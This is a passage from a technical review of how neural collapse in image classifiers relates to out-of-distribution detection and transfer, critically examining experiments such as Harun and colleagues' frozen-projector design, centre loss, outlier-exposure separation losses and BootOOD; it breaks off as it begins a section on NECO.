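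*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) examines LogitNorm, a related method that normalizes the logits instead of the features during training. In a CIFAR-10 network with only two feature dimensions, so that the features could be plotted, images of house numbers had short feature vectors, as the 2023 paper would predict. But LogitNorm also removed nearly all variation along many directions of feature space. The density score got part of its signal from directions like these, so a training change that makes the length of feature vectors more informative can make their direction less informative.

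## Experiments that vary collapse between layers

Collapse also varies within a single network and is strongest in the last hidden layers, so researchers can compare tightly and loosely clustered features from the same training run. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, concluded from such comparisons that collapse helps a network detect novel inputs but makes its features less useful for learning new classes. They then built a network in which the features stay spread out in one part and collapse in another.

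They want both abilities because a system that keeps encountering new kinds of object must detect that an object is new and then learn to recognize it. To measure the second ability, transfer, they freeze the trained network and compute its features for images of the new classes. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, on those features and record its error rate on held-out images.

### Correlations across layers

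Harun and colleagues trained VGG17, a convolutional network, on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 127,000 training images. They measured the NC1 value, the transfer error and the FPR95 of the energy score at various layers, using four novel datasets. The NC1 value had a correlation of 0.77 with FPR95 and $-0.60$ with transfer error. Since lower NC1 values mean more collapse, the more collapsed layers tended to be better at detection and worse at transfer. A ResNet-18 showed the same pattern.

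These correlations don't measure the size of the effect, because Harun and colleagues pooled the four datasets by rescaling the errors on each one so that the best layer scored 0 and the worst scored 1. FPR95 values of 95%, 96% and 97% would become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so would values of 20%, 50% and 80%. The layers also differ in depth, which is a confounder.

The energy score is also hard to apply to inner layers, because it needs logits and only the last layer produces them. The paper's appendix describes probes for the transfer tests but does not explain how inner layers get energy scores. For later experiments, Harun and colleagues report an inner layer's classification error on ImageNet-100 (15.52%, against 12.62% for the whole network), which implies that they trained a separate probe on the familiar classes. If so, an inner layer may detect novel images poorly because its probe is poor,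 even if its features separate them well from familiar ones. A distance-based score would avoid this problem because it needs no logits.

### A spread-out encoder and a collapsed projector

The encoder of the proposed network is an ordinary VGG, ResNet or vision transformer, and its output is used for transfer. A two-layer projector follows. For a VGG17, it widens the 512 features to 2,048 and then reduces them to 512 again. The projector feeds a linear classifier, whose logits give both the predicted class and the energy score.

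Two changes keep the encoder's features spread out. The first adds a loss term, the entropy regularizer. The second replaces batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics from the whole training batch, with group normalization, which uses statistics from each image separately. Harun and colleagues argue that batch statistics from familiar images are poorly suited to novel images.

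To make the projector collapse, they set its weights to a simplex and freeze them. They also apply L2 normalization to its output, citing the finding by Haas and colleagues that this speeds up collapse. For a layer of width $D$, the frozen weights are based on the matrix

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{D}{D-1}}\left(I - \frac{1}{D}\mathbf 1 \mathbf 1^\top\right),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The justification is that a collapsing network would arrive at a simplex anyway, so fixing one in advance should not reduce accuracy. Zhu, Ding and colleagues had found this for the last layer of a ResNet-18.

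But this matrix does not pull classes together. Multiplying a vector by $M$ subtracts the average of its coordinates from each coordinate and then multiplies the result by a constant, which is 1.001 for $D=512$. Two feature vectors that differ in any direction other than $\mathbf 1$ stay almost exactly as far apart as before. The simplex in $M$ also has 512 corners, one for each coordinate, whereas the simplex in neural collapse has one for each class. (The projector's layers have unequal input and output widths, so their weights can't be exactly this square matrix, and the paper does not explain how it was adapted.)

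The clustering in the projector must therefore come mostly from the trained parts around it, the activation function between its layers, and L2 normalization. Freezing the projector apparently makes the encoder separate the classes more. The encoder's NC1 value was 13.95 with a trainable projector and 2.18 with a frozen one, and the error of a classifier on the encoder's features fell from 23.64% to 15.52%.

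### The entropy regularizer

The regularizer relies on a link between collapse and differential entropy, which measures how spread out a continuous distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\int p(z)\,\log p(z)\,dz .$$

Differential entropy can be negative, unlike the entropy of a label. Suppose class $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data, and its features have density $p_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. The features as a whole then have density $p=\sum_k \pi_k p_k$. Harun and colleagues prove that the differential entropy $H(p)$ falls without limit if every class shrinks to a point.

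The proof takes two steps. First, the entropy of the whole exceeds the average entropy of the classes only by the information that the features carry about the class, which is at most $\log C$:

$$H(p) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{C} \pi_k H(p_k) + \log C .$$

Second, a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance, which gives an upper limit for each class:

$$H(p_k) \;\le\; \frac d2 \log\left(\frac{2\pi e}{d}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_k\right).$$

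As the within-class variance $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_k$ goes to zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity. With 100 classes, $\log C$ is only 4.6 nats (units of entropy based on the natural logarithm), so it cannot offset this decrease.

The entropy of a 512-dimensional Gaussian falls quickly as its standard deviation shrinks. If the standard deviation is $\sigma$ in every direction, the entropy is $512\log\sigma$ plus a constant, so halving $\sigma$ lowers the entropy by $512 \log 2$, or about 355 nats.

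Adding $-\alpha H(p)$ to the loss, with $\alpha>0$, therefore makes the loss grow without limit as the layer where the term applies approaches exact collapse. The converse of the proposition is false, because entropy also falls without limit if the features flatten along a single direction while the classes still overlap in all the others. Low entropy therefore doesn't prove collapse, although the two tended to occur together across the layers of VGG17, where entropy and the NC1 value had a correlation of 0.88.

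Entropy also depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature vector in 512 dimensions adds 355 nats but leaves the NC1 value unchanged. A network could reduce a penalty on raw entropy just by making its features longer.

To estimate entropy from a batch of $N$ images, Harun and colleagues use the distance from each feature vector to its nearest neighbour:

$$H \approx \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \log\left(N \min_{i\ne n}\|z_n-z_i\|\right) + \log 2 + \gamma ,$$

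where $\gamma\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. In a dense region, neighbours are close and the logarithm is low. This is the version for one dimension. In $d$ dimensions, the sum of the log distances has an extra factor of $d$ and the constants differ, but the constants have no effect on training and $\alpha$ can absorb the factor.

Without the constants, and with each vector divided by its length ($\bar z = z/\|z\|$), the loss term is

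$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \log\left(\min_{i\ne n}\|\bar z_n-\bar z_i\|\right).$$

Harun and colleagues normalize the vectors because unusually long ones would distort the distances. Normalizing them also prevents the network from lowering the loss just by lengthening its features.

The formula contains no class labels, but in practice it mostly pushes images of the same class apart. In a batch of 512 images from 100 classes, each image has about five others from its own class on average. Once the classes form clusters, an image's nearest neighbour is usually one of these. The push is mild at first. With $\alpha=0.05$, the value in the main experiments, halving every nearest-neighbour distance adds only $0.05\log2$, or 0.035, to the total loss.

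### Results on ImageNet-100

Harun and colleagues compared the full design with ordinary networks on eight novel datasets. All measurements for the ordinary networks come from the usual features. ViT-T is a small vision transformer.

| Network | Measured at | NC1 value | FPR95 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, ordinary | Features | 0.766 | 94.92% | 49.54% |
| VGG17, full design | Encoder | 2.175 | 87.62% | 41.85% |
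| | Projector | 0.393 | 65.10% | 66.36% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | Features | 1.11 | 97.40% | 49.42% |
| ResNet-18, full design | Encoder | 1.762 | 86.17% | 47.72% |
| | Projector | 0.341 | 69.70% | 63.08% |
| ViT-T, ordinary | Features | 2.467 | 90.17% | 52.68% |
| ViT-T, full design | Encoder | 5.769 | 90.89% | 52.63% |
| | Projector | 2.748 | 83.16% | 63.53% |

Detection improved by 29.8 percentage points for VGG17, 27.7 for ResNet-18 and 7.0 for ViT-T when it used the projector instead of the ordinary features. Classification error rose by less than one point in each case. In all three networks, the projector was more collapsed than the encoder, better at detection and worse at transfer, as Harun and colleagues predicted.

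Other rows of the table do not fit the prediction. The ordinary VGG17 and ResNet-18 were more collapsed than the encoders of the full design but worse at detection. The ViT-T projector was less collapsed than the ordinary ViT-T (NC1 of 2.748 against 2.467) but better at detection. More than half of the ViT-T improvement came from CIFAR-100, where FPR95 fell from 91.70% to 60.81%. The improvement on the other seven datasets averaged 3.6 points.

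Some of the "novel" datasets also overlap with the training data, although Harun and colleagues define novel classes as separate from the training classes. ImageNet-R consists of drawings and other artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, including some in ImageNet-100. STL-10 has a dog class, and 19 of the 100 training classes are dog breeds. Under the OpenOOD v1.5 convention, dog photographs would be familiar inputs for these networks, but Harun and colleagues count accepting one as an error. The overlap affects every network in the comparison, so it does not explain the differences between them, but it makes the absolute error rates hard to interpret.

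NINCO avoids this problem because its creators selected images that contain no objects from ImageNet classes. On NINCO, FPR95 for VGG17 fell from 93.11% to 67.69%, close to the average improvement. None of the networks could detect photographs of aircraft, for which FPR95 was always above 98%. This may be because ImageNet-100 includes the class "wing", which in ImageNet means an aircraft wing.

### Nine versions of one network

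In their ablations, Harun and colleagues change one component at a time. These ablations are a better test of whether collapse explains the improvement because they compare the same layer of the same architecture, so differences in depth matter much less. The next table sorts the VGG17 versions from most to least collapsed at the projector.

| Change to the full design | NC1 value | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
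| Classifier also frozen as a simplex | 0.088 | 69.49% |
| No entropy regularizer | 0.260 | 67.46% |
| Projector twice as wide | 0.320 | 69.73% |
| Batch instead of group normalization | 0.372 | 69.47% |
| Projector with one layer | 0.375 | 87.37% |
| None | 0.393 | 65.10% |
| Entropy regularizer twice as strong | 0.428 | 65.87% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.00% |
| No L2 normalization | 0.579 | 68.93% |

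Two of these comparisons support the paper's explanation. Freezing the projector lowered NC1 from 0.498 to 0.393 and improved FPR95 by 8.9 points. Adding L2 normalization lowered NC1 from 0.579 to 0.393 and improved FPR95 by 3.8 points, though about two thirds of that gain came from photographs of flowers.

The table as a whole does not support this claim. All five versions that collapsed more than the full design were worse at detection. Across the nine versions, the correlation between NC1 and FPR95 is only 0.06, or 0.12 without the one-layer projector. An ideal intermediate level of collapse would not explain the results either, because three versions with similar NC1 values, between 0.37 and 0.40, have FPR95 values of 65.10%, 69.47% and 87.37%.

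The one-layer projector is the clearest exception. Its NC1 value was less than a quarter of its encoder's (0.375 against 1.673), but its FPR95 was slightly worse (87.37% against 86.55%). This layer has 512 outputs, so it can hold the square matrix $M$ exactly. If it did, the projector would only subtract each vector's average coordinate and normalize its length, and these two operations would largely explain the lower NC1 value. Features can therefore have a much lower NC1 value without being more useful for detection.

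The version with a frozen classifier was the most collapsed, and its results depended heavily on which novel data was used. Compared with the full design, it improved FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 48.23% to 26.45% but worsened it on flowers from 42.35% to 73.04%.

The reported results do not show how much FPR95 varies between training runs, so differences of two or three points may be noise. If Harun and colleagues chose the full design's depth, width and regularizer strength using these same eight datasets, that may also be part of why it looks best. Neither problem could easily explain the 22-point difference between one and two projector layers.

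In these experiments, the full design detects novel images better than the ordinary networks when energy is the score, but the results don't show that a lower NC1 value is the reason. For example, the second projector layer adds a nonlinear step between the encoder and the classifier, which may change the logits in ways that NC1 does not measure.

### Weak baselines and label smoothing

The improvements look large partly because the ordinary networks performed so badly. Random guessing gives an FPR95 of about 95%. The ordinary VGG17 did no better than that, and the ordinary ResNet-18 did slightly worse. The energy score can work much better on ImageNet-100. *FEVER-OOD* (2025), which regularizes the last layer to make energy more informative, reports an average FPR95 of 36.50%, although its setup differs too much for a direct comparison.

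Harun and colleagues used only the energy score for detection, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best score depends on the network. This is true even among scores based on logits. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), a combination of logits like the one in energy worked best for a MobileNetV3, one more like the softmax probability worked best for a ResNet-50d, and the maximum logit alone worked best for a Swin transformer.

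Label smoothing is another possible reason for the weak baselines. Normally, the training target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. With label smoothing of 0.1 and 100 classes, the targets are 0.901 and 0.001. Harun and colleagues used this setting for all their cross-entropy training, including the ordinary networks, because earlier work had found that smoothing strengthens collapse.

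Smoothing limits how far apart the logits can usefully grow. The loss for an image is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the smoothed targets, which happens when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by

$$\log\frac{0.901}{0.001} \approx 6.8 .$$

Without smoothing, a larger margin always reduces the loss. Suppose the logits of each image average zero. With smoothing, a perfectly fitted training image then has a negative energy of 6.84, and an input whose logits are all zero has a negative energy of $\log 100$, or 4.61. The gap is only 2.2. If training without smoothing reached a margin of 15, the gap would be 10.2.

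FPR95 depends only on the order of inputs, and a small gap does not change the order of these two. But a small gap leaves little room for familiar images to vary. A familiar test image with a margin of 4 would have a negative energy of 4.99, only 0.39 above the input with no evidence for any class.

*Supplementary materials for ENCORE* (2026) contains a related formula for networks with simplex geometry in which each logit is a scale $\kappa$ times the cosine between the features and a class's weight vector. For a familiar input at a small angle $\theta$ to its class's weight vector and a novel input at right angles to all of them, the energy gap is roughly

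$$\kappa\left(1-\frac{\theta^2}{2}\right)-\log C .$$

Tighter classes reduce $\theta$, but this has little effect on the gap once $\theta$ is small. With $\kappa=6.7$, reducing $\theta$ from 0.3 radians (17 degrees) to zero widens the gap by 0.3, while doubling $\kappa$ would widen it by more than 6. NC1 does not depend on scale, which may be the main influence on energy.

*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that label smoothing worsened detection at every strength tested, and more so at higher strengths, even though it improved accuracy. One proposed explanation is that label smoothing resembles outlier exposure, a method that trains a network to give nearly uniform probabilities for known outliers. Label smoothing also pushes probabilities toward uniform, but more weakly and for familiar images.

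*Well-classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares cross-entropy with a loss that gives extra weight to examples the network already classifies well. With label smoothing on CIFAR-10, cross-entropy gave the data an energy of about $-5$, while the lowest energy found away from the data was $-2.3$. The alternative loss widened this gap, giving $-12.3$ on the data and $-0.8$ away from it.

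Label smoothing also makes softmax scores worse at identifying a classifier's own mistakes, according to *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024). This task differs from detecting novel inputs, and the paper leaves to future work how smoothing affects novelty detection with scores such as energy.

The ordinary networks and the full design were trained with the same smoothing, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect. But the new projector might improve detection mainly by repairing damage that smoothing does to the energy score. If so, it would help less in networks trained without smoothing. Training both designs without smoothing would show whether this is the case. The closest available evidence comes from networks trained with a squared-error loss, apparently without smoothing. Their FPR95 was 6.7 points worse than with cross-entropy,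 but the difference can't be attributed to smoothing alone, because the squared-error loss also trains the logits towards fixed values.

Label smoothing is also a problem for the paper's main claim. If it strengthens collapse, as Harun and colleagues assume, but worsens detection, then stronger collapse does not reliably improve detection.

### Transfer to new classes

The claim that collapse harms transfer has better support. Hui and colleagues found that more collapsed networks were worse at learning finer classes. Harun and colleagues also varied the regularizer directly in an ordinary VGG17 trained on ten ImageNet classes. As $\alpha$ increased from 0 to 1, the average transfer error fell at every step, from 77.78% to 64.96%. But spreading the features raised the error on the ten training classes from 9.20% to 12.80%.

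In the main experiments, however, the regularizer improved transfer less than the change of normalization did. Adding the regularizer to VGG17 reduced the encoder's transfer error from 44.56% to 41.85%, while replacing batch normalization with group normalization reduced it from 51.96% to 41.85%. With batch normalization, the design transferred worse than the ordinary VGG17, whose error was 49.54%. Group normalization made the encoder less collapsed, but it could also help for the reason Harun and colleagues give, that novel images have different batch statistics.

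The benefit also varied with the architecture. The full design reduced transfer error by 7.69 points for VGG17, 1.70 for ResNet-18 and only 0.05 for ViT-T. The version with a frozen classifier was an exception to the general pattern, because its encoder was less collapsed than that of the full design (NC1 of 3.79 against 2.18) but its transfer error was much higher, at 57.42%.

Harun and colleagues infer from the opposite trends that a single feature space cannot be good at both detection and transfer, but their own encoder results suggest otherwise. The regularizer made the VGG17 encoder less collapsed and improved its transfer, as intended, but it also improved FPR95 from 90.83% to 87.62%. Group normalization also improved both, lowering FPR95 from 93.90% to 87.62%. These detection results are still poor, and they may depend on the probes that supply the encoder's logits. Even so, the trade-off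 appears between the encoder and the projector, but not when the amount of collapse within the encoder changes.

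## Experiments with loss terms that tighten classes or push outliers away

Harun and colleagues changed a network's architecture and normalization along with its loss, so it is hard to tell which change improved detection. Simpler experiments keep an ordinary network and add a loss term that acts on its features. Some terms pull the features of each class together, while others push the features of outliers, which stand in for novel inputs during training, away from the classes.

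### Centre loss

Wen, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, introduced centre loss for systems that have to tell apart people who were not in the training data. The method keeps a centre $c_k$ for each class and penalizes each feature vector's squared distance from the centre of its own class:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{centre}} = \frac12\sum_i \|h_i - c_{y_i}\|^2 .$$

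The sum runs over a batch, and the full loss is the cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times this term. After each batch, every centre moves part of the way towards the average of its class's features in that batch. With $\lambda=0.003$, accuracy at judging whether two photographs show the same person rose from 97.4% to 99.3% on a standard test.

The gradient of centre loss with respect to $h_i$ is $h_i - c_{y_i}$, so each example moves straight towards its own centre. The other centres don't appear in the gradient, so it promotes NC1 but not NC2. Wen and colleagues point out that centre loss alone would shrink all features and centres to zero, so the cross-entropy has to keep the classes apart.

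Centre loss also differs from the NC1 value in what it penalizes. In the loose set of the three-class example, the average squared distance from the class mean is 0.36. Adding the vertical scatter doubles it to 0.72, and halving every feature vector in the original set reduces it to 0.09. The NC1 value is 0.24 in all three cases.

### A test on CIFAR-10

*Don't Collapse Your Features* reports that centre loss made a ResNet-18 slightly more accurate but worse at detecting novel inputs. The paper's detector combines the outputs of the network's second and fourth stages, so that its features contain information about texture as well as objects. It normalizes these features and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. A small additional network, the calibration head, combines this distance with the largest cosine similarity to a class mean and the entropy of the predicted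 probabilities. The head learns to separate 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from 5,000 images of house numbers and 2,000 of random noise.

The last four columns give AUROC for each set of novel images and their mean:

| Version | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Noise | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With centre loss | 93.40% | 91.63% | 89.55% | 99.80% | 93.66% |
| Without centre loss | 93.11% | 93.72% | 90.79% | 100.00% | 94.83% |
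| With centre loss, head trained on noise only | 93.52% | 92.22% | 89.14% | 99.97% | 93.77% |

The gap of 1.17 points in mean AUROC comes from one run of each version. Only the version with centre loss has repeat runs. Over five random seeds, its mean AUROC averaged 93.37%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points and a range from 92.09% to 94.48%. If the other version varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is as large as the gap.

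The result for CIFAR-100 is more convincing than the one for house numbers. On CIFAR-100, the five runs with centre loss averaged 89.30%, with a standard deviation of 0.39 points, and the run without it was 1.49 points above that average. On house numbers, the run without centre loss was only about one standard deviation above the average of the runs with it. The evidence that centre loss does harm therefore comes mostly from one run and one set of novel images.

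The house-number results have another problem. The 5,000 images that trained the head and the 21,032 test images don't overlap, but they come from the same dataset. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) warns that this lets a model memorize the signature of a test dataset, which inflates AUROC. Its own benchmark trains on far outliers when testing on near ones, and the reverse. In this experiment the effect seems small, since AUROC on house numbers was slightly higher when the head trained on noise alone. (The preprint's text reports a drop to 89.14%, but that is the figure for CIFAR-100.)

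Both versions had the same head, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect. The preprint's comparison with other detectors is less fair because it applied scores such as energy and nearest-neighbour distance to a network that was only 87.1% accurate.

### Two explanations for the harm

In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, the measure of between-class spread relative to within-class spread rose from 2.5 to 7.5 with centre loss, so the classes ended up further apart relative to their size. This counts against the preprint's suggestion that centre loss draws the classes closer together and leaves less room between them for novel inputs. Centre loss can shrink the whole arrangement, but the detector normalizes the features before measuring distances, which undoes any uniform shrinkage.

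The other suggestion is that tight classes distort the covariance matrix that the Mahalanobis distance uses. The preprint adds $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ to the diagonal of this matrix so that it has an inverse. In a formal argument, it supposes that the classes have become so tight that only this $\varepsilon$ remains. A novel input halfway between two class means that are $\Delta$ apart then scores

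$$\frac{(\Delta/2)^2}{\varepsilon},$$

which is low if $\Delta$ is small. But $\varepsilon$ is tiny, so $\Delta$ would have to be very small. If the two means are at right angles, the halfway point scores 50,000, while training images average at most 512, the number of feature dimensions. For the halfway point to score 512, the means would have to be only 8 degrees apart.

A more plausible cause is the mismatch between training and test features described earlier. Centre loss could widen this mismatch because it directly tightens only the training features. Estimating the covariance from held-out images would test this explanation.

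### Why tightening leaves a novel input in place

Input B in the three-class example has the features $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ and lies 0.14 from the mean of class 1. In the loose set, the variance along each axis of the plane is 0.18. The score uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is $0.02/0.18 = 0.11$ for B and $0.36/0.18 = 2$ for every training example, so B looks more familiar than any of the training data.

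Tightening the classes tenfold reduces the variance to 0.0018. The training examples still score 2, but B now scores 11.1, even though it has not moved, because the detector measures distance in smaller units.

This helps only if test images from familiar classes also move closer to their class means. A class 1 test image that stays 0.3 from the mean scores $0.09/0.0018 = 50$, so the detector still ranks B as more familiar than that image.

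Centre loss has no term for B because it sums only over training examples. In a real network, all inputs share the same weights, so training can still move B indirectly, though not necessarily in a useful direction.

Spreading classes apart can help when tightening them is not enough. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022) tested the two effects separately in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. A loss term that tightens classes was enough for good accuracy, and adding a term that spreads them apart raised average AUROC by 2%. The spreading term did not work well on its own.

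### Pushing outliers out of the class subspace

To move inputs like B directly, the loss needs a term for inputs outside the known classes. Outlier exposure, which trains for uniform probabilities on images from none of the classes, uses this one:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{OE}} = -\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^C \log p_c(x).$$

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also separate the features. They use the fact that collapsed features lie along the weight vectors, which leaves most directions of feature space nearly empty. An outlier's features lie entirely in those empty directions if they are at right angles to every weight vector:

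$$\hat h\cdot\hat w_c = 0 \quad\text{for every class } c,$$

where the hats mark vectors divided by their length. The separation loss is the average departure from this condition:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sep}} = \frac1C\sum_{c=1}^C |\hat h\cdot\hat w_c| .$$

The absolute value is necessary because the weight vectors sum to zero under exact collapse, so without it the average would be zero for every input.

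Outlier exposure has almost the same goal. If the weight vectors sum to zero and there are no biases, the probabilities are uniform only when all logits are zero, so the feature vector must be zero or at right angles to every weight vector. But a network can make the probabilities nearly uniform just by shortening the feature vector. With $w_c = 5\mu_c$, shrinking B's feature vector to a tenth of its length cuts its outlier exposure loss from 4.50 to 1.15, near the minimum of 1.10. Its separation loss stays at 0.66 because that loss depends only on direction. Input A, which already lies mostly outside the class subspace, has a separation loss of 0.08.

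The plots in the paper fit this account. Outlier exposure moved the features of house-number images away from those of the known classes, but left them almost in the same subspace.

Wu and colleagues also add a clustering loss for familiar images, $-\hat h\cdot\hat w_y$. It tightens the classes as centre loss does, but by angle, and around the weight vectors instead of separate centres. The full loss is

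$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{clu}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{OE}} + \beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{sep}},$$

with $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The first two terms apply to familiar images and the last two to outliers.

Their detection score is the maximum softmax probability plus the average absolute cosine from the separation loss. The cosine term can add little, because it equals $2/C$ for a fully collapsed training example, or 0.02 with 100 classes. Leaving it out raised FPR95 only from 29.47% to 29.96% on CIFAR-100, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the training.

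### How much depends on the outliers

For the CIFAR experiments, Wu and colleagues took a partly trained wide ResNet and trained it for another 50 epochs with 300,000 outliers from a large collection of small web images. They added their own two terms halfway through. The next table gives the average FPR95 on house numbers, textures and three sets of scenes:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
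| No outliers, energy score | 35.69% | 62.75% |
| Outlier exposure | 3.36% | 37.77% |
| Outlier exposure and clustering | 3.62% | 39.91% |
| Outlier exposure and separation | 2.65% | 33.30% |
| All three | 2.49% | 29.47% |

Most of the improvement comes from including outliers in training. Ordinary outlier exposure accounts for 97% of the reduction from the first row to the last on CIFAR-10 and 75% on CIFAR-100.

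The further gain on CIFAR-100 is still well supported. Over five repetitions, FPR95 averaged 36.29% (standard deviation about 1.1 points) with outlier exposure and 29.50% with the full method. On ImageNet, the full method lowered FPR95 from 59.66% to 56.73% for a ResNet-50, but only from 57.51% to 56.88% for a vision transformer.

The clustering loss made detection slightly worse when added to outlier exposure alone, in line with the centre-loss result. But it improved FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 3.8 points when the separation loss was also used. Tightening may help mainly when something else keeps novel inputs away from the classes.

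Three other results suggest that the separation loss works as intended:

- In an ordinary network, the average cosine between unseen novel features and the weight vector of the predicted class was 0.47. With the full method it was almost exactly zero, while for familiar images it was 0.75.
- Pushing outliers away from the weight vectors by ordinary distance instead of angle gave an FPR95 of 43.20% on CIFAR-100, worse than outlier exposure alone.
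- The gain shrank from 8.3 points to 2.2 in a network with only 64 feature dimensions for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, where the weight vectors may leave no direction free.

The average cosine between the novel features and the class means fell from 0.81 to 0.31, so the novel features were still not at right angles to the familiar classes. Familiar features also had a larger share outside the span of the weight vectors than before.

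The choice of outliers limits any method of this kind. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their benchmarks but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits look very different from natural images. Outlier exposure also made a ResNet-18 worse at classifying familiar objects under changed conditions. They attribute this to training the model to be uncertain over a wide range of inputs.

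### Outliers made from the training features

An engineer may not have suitable outliers. *BootOOD* makes its own by mixing the features of two training images from different classes:

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda)h_j ,$$

where $\lambda$ is now a random number between 0 and 1. The method first trains the network until it collapses, so that the centred class means form a simplex with a common length $m$. The centred mixture of two class means then has the squared length

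$$m^2\left[1-2\lambda(1-\lambda)\frac{C}{C-1}\right].$$

Mixtures are therefore always shorter than the class means. In the three-class example, the point halfway between classes 1 and 2 is $(0.25, 0.43, 0)$, which has length 0.5. A halfway mixture is 0.67 times as long as a class mean with ten classes, and 0.70 times as long with 100.

The paper assumes that near novel images fall between the known classes. Because these images share so much with the known ones, making their feature vectors short should be easier than making them at right angles to every class.

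To train for short features, *BootOOD* tracks the typical distance of familiar features from the global mean and sets several smaller target radii, usually four. For each mixture, it picks a target radius $\rho_s$ and applies three losses. The first trains an extra output layer, the radius head, to classify which target was picked. The second is a squared penalty that pulls the mixture's distance from the global mean, $r$, towards $\rho_s$. The third is a separation loss, like that of Wu and colleagues, that turns the mixture away from the weight vectors. The method discards the radius head at test time.

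The head can't learn much about feature norms from these labels. The published algorithm picks the target at random, whatever the mixture looks like, so the head's best strategy is to give all four targets equal probability. The squared penalty also loses its distinction between targets on average:

$$\mathbb E\,(r-\rho_s)^2 = (r-\bar\rho)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\rho_s).$$

It pulls every mixture towards the mean target radius $\bar\rho$ instead of sorting mixtures into four shells. The algorithm first rescales each mixture to length 1, so $r$ reflects the mixture's direction more than its original length. The code may differ from this description.

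The mixtures also exist only in feature space, so their losses can change the network only through the two training images in each mixture. Any effect on a real novel image such as B is therefore indirect. As long as the class means form a simplex, the number of classes fixes the length of a halfway mixture relative to the means.

*BootOOD* tests several detection scores on the resulting ResNet-18 networks. The AUROCs for near novel images, averaged over three runs, were:

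| Training data | Max. softmax probability | Entropy | Feature norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.17% | 88.32% | 92.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.31% | 83.09% | 43.09% |
| ImageNet-200 | 84.16% | 82.95% | 74.75% |

The method is meant to make the feature norm informative, but the norm was the best score only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it was below chance, meaning that novel images tended to have longer features than familiar ones. This conflicts with the paper's description of its CIFAR-100 plot as showing shorter features for novel images.

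The main results use the best score for each dataset. According to the paper, these scores were selected using only familiar validation images, which can't show how well a score detects novel ones. Even with these choices, the gains over the best score on an ordinary network were only 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 on ImageNet-200. For far novel images on ImageNet-200, AUROC was 89.32%, compared with 90.13% for the softmax probability of an ordinary network.

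The ablations on CIFAR-100 suggest that the radius losses have an effect, despite doubts about how they work. Removing them lowered AUROC by 4.2%, while removing the separation loss lowered it by 0.7%. Skipping the initial collapse phase lowered AUROC by 2.6% but also lowered accuracy by 1.1%, so this ablation doesn't isolate the effect of collapse.

### What each method moves

The three methods act on different parts of feature space:

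| Method | Spread within classes | Place of outliers | Source of outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre loss | Reduces it directly | No term for them | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Reduces it directly | Moves them out of the class subspace | 300,000 real images |
| *BootOOD* | Reduces it through long ordinary training | Pulls mixtures inward and away from the weight vectors | Mixed training features |

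The ablation by Wu and colleagues is the most informative of these experiments about the effect of collapse, because it adds tightening and separation to the same network one at a time. However, even its baseline uses outlier exposure, so it does not show what tightening does without outliers. The centre-loss experiment comes closer, because its network was given no outliers until the calibration stage, but it needs repeat runs without centre loss for comparison.

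Real outliers were not always better than synthetic ones. For near novel images on CIFAR-10, *BootOOD* reports an AUROC of 94.14% for ordinary outlier exposure and 92.40% for its own method, but on CIFAR-100 its own method scored higher. It also reports only 89.10% on CIFAR-10 for the method of Wu and colleagues. This may be due to a poor reproduction, since that network's accuracy was 86.1%, compared with about 95.5% in the original paper.

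Novel inputs that resemble the training data remain hard to detect even when the network is trained with real outliers. For a CIFAR-10 network, adding the clustering and separation losses to outlier exposure reduced FPR95 on house numbers from 1.40% to 0.40%. On CIFAR-100 images, which are more likely to resemble the training data, FPR95 fell only from 25.05% to 24.60%, and AUROC dropped slightly, from 94.86% to 94.60%.

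## Tests of detectors built on the collapsed geometry

Engineers often have to use a classifier as it is, because retraining costs too much or might reduce accuracy. For this situation, several researchers have designed detection scores that flag inputs whose features do not fit the geometry of neural collapse. The best known are NECO (ICLR 2024) and NCI (CVPR 2025).

### NC5: novel inputs at right angles to the classes

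NECO is based on a proposed fifth part of neural collapse. Ben Ammar and colleagues claim that as training continues, the average feature vector of a novel dataset, $\mu_{\text{novel}}$, turns perpendicular to every class mean:

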